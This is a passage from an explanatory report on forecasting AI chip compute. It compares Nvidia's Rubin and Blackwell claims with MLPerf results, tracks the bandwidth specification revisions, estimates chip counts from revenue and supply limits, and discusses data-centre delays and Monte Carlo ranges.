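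Nvidia's launch claims need the same care. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, by chuanli11, sorts the figures of January 2026 into specifications, Nvidia's claims and the writer's own guesses. Nvidia claims 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training and 5 times for inference (running a finished model), both in NVFP4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026) reports the larger number as "up to 5x" in some workloads. Dividing Rubin's dense rating of 35,000 by 3.5 and its sparse rating of 50,000 by 5 gives the same Blackwell figure, 10,000. The inference claim therefore compares Rubin's sparse rating with a Blackwell rating that the training claim treats as dense, and comparing only dense ratings reduces the claimed speedup to 3.5 times.

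Forecasters have a practical reason to prefer the dense figure. Rubin can drop two of every four values in certain calculations while a model runs, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026). But Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy, and nobody had tuned software for it by July.

### Rubin's specification went up, then down

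Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. It often limits how fast a model can answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new piece of text. The bandwidth figure for Rubin has changed several times.

| Date | Bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | Final figure ÷ this figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 1.48 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 0.94 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 0.87 |
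| Later press reports | About 20 | 0.96 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 1 |

The first four figures come from Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributes the January increase to competition with AMD, whose MI455X was to have 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia asked memory makers to run each connection faster than the industry standard required. Windows Report said that SK hynix and Samsung struggled to do so, and it expected early shipments to reach only about 20 TB/s.

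In October Nvidia lowered its official bandwidth figures for Vera Rubin. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) describes the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet, although Nvidia had commented on it publicly by 29 October, according to *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026). Nvidia's product page lists the lower figures, 19.2 TB/s per GPU and 1,400 TB/s per rack. Rubin's bandwidth is now slightly below that of the AMD chip it was supposed to beat.

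PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the same revision lowered the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s and raised that of the rack's outside network from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. Arithmetic speed and GPU memory per rack stayed the same. The cuts were larger for the NVL8, a smaller server with eight GPUs. Its total bandwidth fell by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB.

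Some specification changes are visible only in the wording. In July, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) relayed an analyst's estimate that Nvidia might halve the memory attached to each rack's CPUs, from about 55 to 28 TB, because memory had become expensive. HardverFokusz's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reported that by October Nvidia's documents had changed from a fixed 1.5 TB per CPU to "up to" 1.5 TB. The new wording would allow for the cut but does not confirm it.

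A fixed discount would have worked poorly for this chip. Taking 10% off the bandwidth announced in January 2026 gives 19.8 TB/s, which is within about 3% of the final figure. Taking 10% off the March 2025 figure gives 11.7 TB/s, and the final figure is 64% higher than that. This is only one chip, but makers may plausibly raise early targets to answer rivals and lower late ones when suppliers can't meet them. Forecasters should put a range on both sides of an announced specification and make it wider for chips that are further from release.

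Rubin Ultra's specifications may change by more than an ordinary range would cover. If SemiAnalysis is right that Nvidia kept only the version with two processor dies instead of four, each package would have half the planned processor silicon and, if memory shrinks in proportion, about half the planned terabyte of memory. The slower memory or shorter stacks that TrendForce described could weaken each package further. Because the package has either two dies or four, the two-die version belongs on its own branch of a scenario tree. That branch also needs a new chip count, since the same amount of silicon makes twice as many of the smaller packages. A forecaster who halves the performance but keeps the old count could mistakenly remove half of Rubin Ultra's compute.

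### Measured speed-ups

The best public measurements come from MLPerf, a set of tests run under common rules by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, in tokens (fragments of words) per second per GPU. In the offline test, the system receives all the questions at once. In the server test, questions arrive over time, and each answer must start within two seconds. The interactive test also requires answers to appear at more than five times the minimum speed set for the server test.

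| System | MLPerf round | GPUs tested | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | v5.1, September 2025 | 8 | 1,253 | 556 | – |
| GB200 | v5.1 | 72 | 4,024 | 2,327 | – |
| GB300 | v5.1 | 72 | 5,842 | 2,907 | – |
| GB200 | v6.1, September 2026 | 288 (72 interactive) | 7,261 | 5,550 | 3,337 |
| GB300 | v6.1 | 288 (72 interactive) | 9,393 | 7,042 | 3,612 |
| Rubin | v6.1 | 72 | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |

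The 2025 figures are from Nvidia (2025), which used NVFP4 on the Blackwell systems. MLCommons did not verify the H200 results. The 2026 figures are the totals in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* divided by the number of GPUs. The Hub lists an accuracy target, 99% of the 16-bit model's score, but no number format, so treating these runs as 4-bit is an assumption. The Hub lists Nvidia's TensorRT software for most of the Blackwell entries. The Rubin entries are previews of a system that was not yet generally available.

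The difference in system size probably matters little for the GB300. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that four racks running together kept 99% of the throughput of four running separately. Such differences can matter in general, though, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) says that chipmakers choose different configurations, models and tests to highlight their strengths.

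The GB300, which contains the improved Blackwell, is the clearest case. Nvidia claimed 1.5 times the NVFP4 compute of the original Blackwell. In its first MLPerf round, the GB300 was 1.45 times as fast as the original in the offline test and 1.25 times as fast in the server test, or 97% and 83% of the claimed figure.

Rubin was 2.3 times as fast as the GB200 in the offline test, 2.9 times in the server test and 2.7 times in the interactive test. The same results are 0.65 to 0.84 of the dense claim of 3.5 times, but only 0.45 to 0.59 of the headline claim of 5 times.

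Nvidia summarized the September results as "up to 3.7x" the GB300. That figure comes from the interactive test on another model, Qwen3-VL, where Rubin processed 1,307 queries a second and the GB300 processed 349. In the offline test on the same model, Rubin was 1.8 times as fast. In January, chuanli11 had guessed that Rubin would deliver 1.5 to 2 times the GB300's performance for most work on untuned software. The offline results on both models fall inside that range, and the interactive results are well above it.

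#### Blackwell against Hopper

At Blackwell's launch in March 2024, Nvidia claimed that the GB200 NVL72 would run large language models up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s. The table shows speedups of 3.2 times offline and 4.2 times in the server test over the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory. The launch claim was for a larger model answering in real time, so the results don't refute it. But they show that an "up to" claim for one favourable workload should never go into the same record as a ratio of specifications.

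This pair also shows that the discount depends on which number formats the forecaster compares. In 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the H200's rated speed, so the measured offline speed-up of 3.2 gives a measured-to-rated ratio of 1.28, which implies a 28% increase instead of a discount. But Hopper chips such as the H200 have no 4-bit mode. If the forecaster compares Blackwell's 4-bit rating with Hopper's 8-bit one, the rated speed-up is about 5, and the same measurement gives a ratio of 0.64, a 36% discount.

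#### Training

Fewer results are available for training. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train one very large model with a quarter of the GPUs the GB200 would need. MLPerf's June 2026 training round included no Nvidia results for Rubin, so there is nothing to compare with that projection. In that round, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, slightly more than the 1.5 times expected from its 4-bit rating.

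Forecasters also need to check which chip produced a result. Nvidia (2026) attributes the fastest DeepSeek-V3 training run, on 8,192 GPUs, to GB300 systems, but the company's benchmark summary describes an 8,192-GPU run on that model with GB200s. A forecaster who calculated a speed-up from this run could attribute the speed-up to the wrong chip generation.

### Software gains and early faults

In July Nvidia announced that CoreWeave had measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues explain that CoreWeave tested an engineering sample of the rack in NVFP4, with TensorRT-LLM, on DeepSeek-R1. It compared the result with that of a GB200 running 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second per user, the speed at which Rubin's lead was greatest.

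Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's lead over a GB300 running July 2026 software at about 2x at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about 4x at 200. They had not verified CoreWeave's figures. A speed-up per megawatt also can't be used as a speed-up per chip, because Rubin uses more power than Blackwell.

In the MLPerf results, Rubin's speedup over the GB200 depends heavily on the age of the GB200's software. In the server test, Rubin was 2.9 times as fast as a GB200 with September 2026 software, but 7 times as fast as the GB200 had been a year earlier. Software and tuning had made the GB200 2.4 times as fast over that year.

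Much of that improvement can come early. Nvidia (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, got up to 2.7 times the GB300's first server result six months later, or about 7,800 tokens per second per GPU. That is more than the larger GB300 system produced in September, and measured against it, Rubin's server lead shrinks from 2.3 times to 2.1 times. The totals in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* imply that 288 GB300s gained a further 30% in the server test between April and September 2026, but only 8% offline. Training may improve more slowly. Lambda, another cloud company, reports that the GB300 trained a small Llama model 18.7% faster than in the previous round.

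A new chip's lead does not necessarily grow as its software improves. In the server test, the GB300 and the GB200 both became 2.4 times as fast in a year, so the GB300's lead hardly changed, going from 1.25 to 1.27 times the GB200's speed. In the offline test, its lead fell from 1.45 to 1.29 times. The two chips are closely related, and most improvements for one probably help the other.

A bigger design change may widen the gap between a chip's rated and actual performance. Hopper's kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations, would not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but not at Rubin's full speed. Ibarra and colleagues say Feynman will need many new kernels, so its first results are likely to fall further below its rating than Rubin's did.

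There is less evidence about faults. Ibarra and colleagues write that the GB200's copper backplane, which connects the GPUs in a rack, had many reliability problems during the ramp, but they give no failure rate. They expect Rubin to be more reliable because Nvidia has learned from Blackwell and removed the cables from the compute trays. Without uptime figures, forecasters have to use judgement to set any discount for early faults.

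The discount should also be temporary. A rack that works badly for six months delivers less compute in that period, but it counts in full in a forecast of the compute available two years later. The discount matters most to a buyer who plans to start a large training run as soon as the first racks arrive.

### Turning past claims into a haircut

The performance haircut follows the same outside-view logic as the one for launch dates. For each past chip, the forecaster calculates

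$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{measured speed-up}}{\text{claimed speed-up}}$$

and fits a distribution to the ratios, preferably on a logarithmic scale because they multiply. Every entry should use dense claims in one number format, the same kind of workload, and software of the same date on both chips. The measurements should also come from about the same point after each launch. A chip gets one entry however many tests it has taken, or a heavily tested chip would dominate the record.

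Under these rules, the real record has two entries, the GB300 at about 0.90 and Rubin at about 0.74. Each figure is the average of the offline and server ratios from the chip's first MLPerf round, with the GB200 as the baseline. Two chips from one company are too few to fit a distribution, so the example uses invented ratios.

Suppose the invented maker's past ratios have a median of 0.85 and a 90% interval of 0.7 to 1.05. Its claimed speed-up of 3 then becomes 2.55, with a range of 2.1 to 3.15. In the planned ramp, the new chip's shares of the eight quarters' shipments add up to 6.5 quarters of full production, so the on-time total is

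$$8 + 6.5 \times (2.55 - 1) \approx 18.1 \text{ million}$$

old-chip equivalents, down from 21 million. The range of speed-ups gives 15.2 to 22 million, and the upper end is above the plan because the maker's chips have sometimes beaten its claims.

The 15% haircut lowers the eight-quarter total by 14% but the first quarter's output by only 7.5%, because most of the chips shipped in that quarter are old ones. It also reduces the loss from each quarter of delay from 2 million old-chip equivalents to 1.55 million, because the new chip is less of an improvement over the old one.

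#### When the haircut doesn't apply

This discount applies only if the forecast counts achieved performance. A forecast in H100e usually counts rated performance, in which case it needs no discount. One Rubin is 4 H100e at 16 bits however fast it runs DeepSeek-R1, and October's bandwidth cut doesn't change that. The total in the invented example would stay at 21 million unless the maker changed the chip's arithmetic rating. Dean's April 2025 projection of 6 H100e for Rubin, by contrast, got the rating itself wrong.

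Discounting a performance claim can make a forecast less accurate. Rubin's rated speed-up over Blackwell at 16 bits is 1.6x, which a 15% discount lowers to 1.36x. But the measured speed-ups on DeepSeek-R1 were 2.3x to 2.9x, largely because Rubin's faster low-precision arithmetic and memory improve its results on that benchmark.

Forecasters can also count the same shortfall twice when they convert rated compute into useful work. They usually multiply by a utilisation rate, the share of the rated speed that a real job achieves. Meta, for example, reported 38% to 43% for training its largest Llama 3.1 model. Suppose a forecaster has already reduced the invented chip's speed-up to 2.55, then assumes 35% utilisation for it and 40% for the old chip because the new chip's software is immature. The effective speed-up falls to 2.2. If the past ratios came from tests on equally immature software,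 they already included that loss, and the forecaster should use 40% for both chips. Early faults can be counted twice in the same way. A forecaster who leaves broken racks out of the installed share has already removed their compute and should not deduct it again.

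## Estimating how many chips exist and how many will be made

Makers seldom publish how many accelerators they have sold, so even the number of existing chips has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that sales were more than 10 million H100e in 2025 and about 20 million in total by the end of that year. These totals leave out several smaller makers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Nvidia and Amazon have each released a figure that shows how far off such estimates can be.

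### Counting chips from revenue

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the compute revenue that the company reports every quarter. It removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chips using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each part by a price:

$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{hardware share} \times \text{chip's share}}{\text{average price}}$$

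Of these four inputs, Nvidia regularly publishes only the first. Prices come from analysts and the press, and it often isn't clear whether they refer to a chip or to a share of a whole server. Estimates for a complete GB200 rack run from about $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that pays for networking, and other companies assemble many of the servers. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one. At those prices, the $11 billion Blackwell brought in during its first quarter would correspond to 262,000 to 333,000 chips.

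Google doesn't publish its TPU revenue, so Epoch AI uses the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, which does the physical design of TPUs and orders them from TSMC. In 2025 Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, mostly paid for by Google. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60% and about $2,860 at 65%, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

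| Input | Epoch AI's range |
|---|---|
| Price of an H100 or H200 in 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| Price of a Blackwell in a GB200 system | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| Price of a Blackwell in a GB300 system | $38,000 to $49,000 |
| Google's spending on TPUs in 2025 | $11 billion to $13 billion |
| Broadcom's margin on TPUs | 50% to 65% |
| TPU v6e: production cost, then price to Google | $1,600 to $1,900, then $3,400 to $5,000 |
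| TPU v7: production cost, then price to Google | $4,600 to $5,500, then $9,800 to $14,700 |

Epoch AI also has to guess which TPUs Google bought. At the median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. Epoch AI counts a v6e as 0.93 H100e and a v7 as 2.33, so the two purchases come to 2.7 million and 2.3 million H100e. A forecaster who needs only total compute can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about the mix than one who needs chip counts.

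Epoch AI combines these ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing every input at random many times. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates 541,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000, which is within a factor of about 1.2 of that estimate. The interval for the v6e is within a factor of 1.3. For the v7, which had only just entered production, the interval runs from 24,000 to 78,000.

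### Two misses and what they imply

In late 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted each package as two GPUs, so this is 3 million packages. Epoch AI's estimate for the same period was 2.54 million packages, about 15% lower. The upper ends of its quarterly intervals add up to 2.97 million, which overstates the upper end for the whole period because it assumes that every quarter's estimate was too low at once. Huang's figure is slightly higher still, but it is a round number.

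Prices alone probably don't explain the gap. If 3 million Blackwells had brought in the same revenue, their average price would have been about $33,000 instead of $39,000, and $33,000 is below the low end of Epoch AI's blended range. Epoch AI may also have assigned too much of the revenue to Hopper, since it estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s and Huang's figure was 4 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate for Hopper and Blackwell is only 2% below Huang's total in number of chips, but 7% below it in compute, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 Hoppers.

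The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Some of the agreement therefore comes from adjusting the estimate to fit that disclosure.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's chips was much further off. In January 2026 its data showed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips shipped over two years, and it said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. The next month Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI had no Trainium revenue to work from, so it had relied on analysts and on two data centres that Amazon built largely for the AI company Anthropic. It thought these held about a million chips, but it had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was. Its current model of the same evidence gives 1.9 million, with a 90%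 interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The interval contains Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI now publishes the model alongside that figure, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

Both misses suggest that the intervals should be wider. Nvidia's Blackwell total was 1.18 times the estimate. If a miss of that size is typical, meaning one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, the 90% interval should extend a factor of 1.3 above and below the estimate. If Trainium2's miss, a factor of 1.8, is typical, the interval should extend a factor of 2.6. One miss for each method is little evidence of what is typical, but an interval just wide enough to include the true value would have needed a factor of 1.2 for Blackwell and 1.8 for Trainium2. A forecaster should therefore use a much wider range for a company that doesn't publish its chip revenue.

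All these figures also cover only past sales, so they leave out chips that a maker has produced but not sold. There can be many of these. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who were still waiting for export approval.

### Forecasting from the scarcest input

For chips that nobody has sold yet, a forecaster can work out how many the supply chain is able to make. The main inputs are processor silicon, which TSMC makes on large discs called wafers, high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and advanced packaging. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, connects the parts through a thin layer of silicon wiring, and the industry measures its capacity in wafers too. A surplus of one input can't replace another, so the scarcest sets the number of chips:

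$$N = y \times \min\left(W d,\ P k,\ \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

Here *W* is the number of processor wafers, *d* the number of chips' worth of working silicon on each, *P* the number of packaging wafers, *k* the number of packages on each, *H* the supply of memory and *h* the memory per chip. The packaging yield *y* applies to silicon, packaging and memory alike, because a failed package ruins the silicon and memory already attached to it.

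The scarcest input to AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to around 85%. Their share of high-bandwidth memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, as Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory and as export controls cut off Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that memory will stay scarce through 2027.

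Processor wafers were a less strict limit, because the four designers used only about a tenth of the world's most advanced ones in 2025 and could get more by outbidding phone makers. That is becoming harder. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which Rubin uses, as a scarce resource that the largest technology companies are competing for. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that this process, its 2-nanometre successor and CoWoS were all in short supply by September.

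#### A case for 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates have risen quickly. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, puts it at 130,000. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce range of 120,000 to 140,000. Capacity in that range would shrink the shortfall from about 20% of demand early in the year to 10% at the end. The remaining shortage is consistent with the July remark by TSMC's chief executive quoted in Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

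Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by twelve overstates the year's output when capacity is growing. If TSMC's packaging capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, it could package 1.2 million wafers in 2026, while twelve months at 130,000 would give 1.56 million. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, so the chips that ship in 2026 depend on capacity from early November 2025 to early November 2026, about 1.1 million wafers.

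We can convert wafers into chips by assuming that every accelerator is a large one, that 12 fit on a wafer, and that accelerators get all the packaging capacity. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) gives 98% as the minimum yield. At that yield, packaging limits the year's shipments to about 13 million chips. Using Epoch AI's lower capacity figure would reduce the limit to 11 million, while fitting 14 chips on a wafer would raise it to 15 million.

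The other two limits in this case are assumptions. Epoch AI values the world's high-bandwidth memory at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, that is enough for 2.6 million chips with the B300's 288 gigabytes, or about 10 million a year. Epoch AI's price range of $10 to $20 a gigabyte makes this estimate vary by a factor of two. Supply is growing, so the case assumes 12 million. The limit for processor wafers depends mostly on how many TSMC gives to AI chips, and the case assumes enough for 14 million chips.

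| Limit on 2026 shipments, millions of chips | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 11 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Memory (assumed) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Processor wafers (assumed) | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

If the three values in each row are equally likely and the rows are independent, the expected output is 11 million chips, the average of the smallest limit in each of the 27 combinations. This is 8% lower than the 12 million forecast from the mean for memory, which is the lowest of the three means. The chance of reaching 12 million is only 44%. Memory is the scarcest input, alone or tied, in 16 of the 27 combinations, and packaging or wafers limit output in the other 11.

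The average falls because good and bad luck don't cancel out. If memory supply comes in at 9 million, the world makes 9 million chips. If it comes in at 15 million, packaging or wafers usually stop production before it gets there. This holds for any set of uncertain limits, because the smallest one can never exceed any particular one of them. Its average therefore can't exceed the average of any of them, including the lowest:

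$$E[\min(A, B, C)] \le \min(E[A], E[B], E[C])$$

The gap is largest when the limits are about equally tight. If all three inputs had memory's range of 9, 12 and 15 million, the expected output would be 10 million, 17% below each input's mean. If the limits in the table were always all low or all high together, the gap would disappear, so whether the suppliers are independent matters as much as how wide the ranges are.

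This calculation covers the whole industry, but a single maker also has to secure its share of packaging capacity. At 12 chips a wafer, the hypothetical maker's 1 million chips a quarter would take 85,000 packaging wafers, more than a fifth of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026. Securing that much capacity is the hardest part of the plan, and a forecaster who accepted the plan without evidence of a booking on this scale would be assuming the maker could do it.

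Plans for later years are less certain. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to allocate orders, so anything ordered that month would arrive in February 2027 at the earliest. Equipment already on order largely determines capacity for the next two or three quarters, but TSMC can still change its plans for later periods.

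### From delivery to operation

The installed share depends on how long delivered chips wait for a building with power and cooling. Chip companies book revenue on delivery, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the finished machine still has to reach its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, with a median of about one quarter. There is little direct evidence for this estimate. CoreWeave used to report an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. But in the first half of that year, many GB200 racks sat unused for months after delivery because of the overheating problems.

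If the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year and every chip waits *L* years, the installed share is

$$s = g^{-L}$$

because the chips running today are the ones that owners had received *L* years ago. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a wait of one quarter means that 74% of the chips are running, and a wait of two quarters means 55%. If growth slows to Dean's 2.25 times a year, the shares rise to 82% and 67%, even though nobody installs chips any faster.

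The adjustment is large for Meta, which had bought chips very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024 but had only 562,000 running. The lag also adds uncertainty. The 90% interval is within a factor of about 1.3 of the estimate for chips owned and about 1.5 for chips in operation.

Assuming the same lag for every chip can give a wrong estimate of how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year before starting and the rest start almost immediately. With growth of 3.3 times a year, a forecaster who applied the typical one-year wait to every chip would estimate that 30% were running. The true share would be 54%, because a third of the newest and largest batch would already be running.

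A shortage of power or buildings can delay far more chips than slow installation can. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the servers and network, so a cluster of 480,000 needs a gigawatt before cooling. Powered space is in effect a fourth limit, and the minimum rule applies to it too. But it can't stay the tightest limit for long without affecting the others. Epoch AI argues that customers will eventually stop buying chips they can't power, so several quarters of healthy sales are evidence that owners had been able to install what they bought.

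#### How many American data centres are late?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American data-centre boom depended on Chinese electrical parts. It used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which estimated that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of capacity expected to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Within days, other outlets claimed that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. The other 7 gigawatts could power about 3.3 million GB200s if all of it went to AI servers, so the claim matters for compute forecasts.

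In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis in June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed that claim. Over the previous six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites the hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they lease. From satellite images, the firm concluded that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

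Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the alarming figure comes from counting announcements. For example, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas but promised only 50 megawatts of it for 2026. Some public estimates counted the full 1.2 gigawatts for that year, 24 times what the company had promised. SemiAnalysis had never expected most such projects to open in 2026, so their delays didn't change its forecast.

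They also describe serious delays to real projects. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius expected 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 from a developer with no American track record. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and then installing the cooling took much longer than putting up the building. In mid-December only about 25 megawatts were running. In New Mexico, Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver a campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects delivery in 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that regulators haven't approved.

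The two sides are partly measuring different things. Half of all announced capacity could be late without much changing a forecast that had already left out most of the late capacity. But a forecast can also be wrong without being revised much. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and one of the successes it lists is a figure of 1.7 gigawatts for CoreWeave at the end of 2026, which matched the company's own guidance six months before that date. The actual results for the year will be a better test.

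For now, SemiAnalysis has the stronger case on 2026, because it checks individual sites and gives a specific explanation for the gap. The headlines don't justify halving the installed share. It makes more sense to discount data centres by stage, as with chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits, and has ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times, much of which takes over a year to arrive.

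#### Do bigger projects take longer?

Epoch AI has argued that delays will grow as AI companies build on a larger scale. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

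Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time. At its growth rate then, 2.2 times a year, OpenAI would have reached $1 trillion worth around 2030, and longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. A trillion is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion, so adding one year per step would give a delay of under two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it assumes the delays accumulate. It argues that investors will want to see the returns from one round of building before they pay for the next.

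So far they haven't waited. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI had also acknowledged that builders can beat the usual times, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. It added that the true effect might be half as large as its guess. A slowdown could still come later, because the longest lead times, those for new factories, apply at around $300 billion.

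A longer lead time doesn't necessarily leave more chips in storage, because chips can go straight into a building whether the company starts it one year ahead or three. But with three years' lead, the company has to choose the site, power supply and cooling long before it knows which chips will arrive, and a mistake in any of them takes longer to correct. A forecaster who uses a lag of one quarter for 2026 should therefore use a wider range of lags for 2029, extended mostly toward longer ones.

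## Combining the uncertainties into one range

A forecaster now has ranges for the slip, the ramp, the number of chips, their performance and later growth. Multiplying all the high ends, and then all the low ends, would give a range that is much too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all go wrong in the same direction. The standard method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with random draws of every input. In simple cases, a short formula that can be worked out on a pocket calculator gives almost the same answer. The formula also shows why chip delays matter a lot to a forecast for next year and very little to one for 2030.

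### Running the simulation

JCGM's *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), part of the international guide to uncertainty in measurement, sets out the general procedure. For accelerators it becomes:

1. Draw a slip for each new chip from the distribution of past delays.
2. Draw the length of the ramp, using the probabilities that go with that slip.
3. Draw the number of chips. If several inputs limit production, draw each limit and take the smallest.
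4. Draw the performance that each chip achieves in practice. (A forecast in rated H100e needs this step only if the specification might change.)
5. Draw a growth rate for the years beyond the roadmap.
6. Compute the total.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 10,000 times and sort the totals from lowest to highest. The 500th is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.

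If the forecast counts only running chips, each run also needs a draw for the installation lag.

For the invented maker, the slip and ramp come from the scenario tree. The speed-up has a median of 2.55 and a range of 2.1 to 3.15, and the maker ships 1 million chips a quarter, within a factor of 1.3. One run might draw a one-quarter slip, a slow ramp, 0.9 million chips a quarter and a speed-up of 2.4. The new chip's shares then add up to 3.5 quarters of full production, so the total is 0.9 × (8 + 3.5 × 1.4), or 11.6 million old-chip equivalents. The next run might draw an on-time launch, a fast ramp, 1.1 million chips a quarter and a speed-up of 2.7. The shares then add up to 6.5 quarters, and the total is 1.1 × (8 + 6.5 × 1.7), or 21 million, the same as the planned total.

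Over many runs the median is about 15 million and the 90% interval is about 10 to 23 million. The maker has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching its plan. The tree put that chance at 32%, but it took the chip count and the speed-up for granted. (The forecast covers only eight quarters, so it needs no growth draw.)

More runs make the ends of the range steadier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, ran their forecast of how many AI models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds 1,000 times. With that many runs, the result labelled as the 5th percentile could easily be anything from the 3.6th to the 6.4th. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, an estimate of the environmental footprint of AI video generation, used 10,000 runs, which narrows that to between about the 4.6th and the 5.4th. Going beyond 10,000 adds little, because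 extra runs don't correct errors in the forecaster's assumptions.

### Choosing a shape for each input

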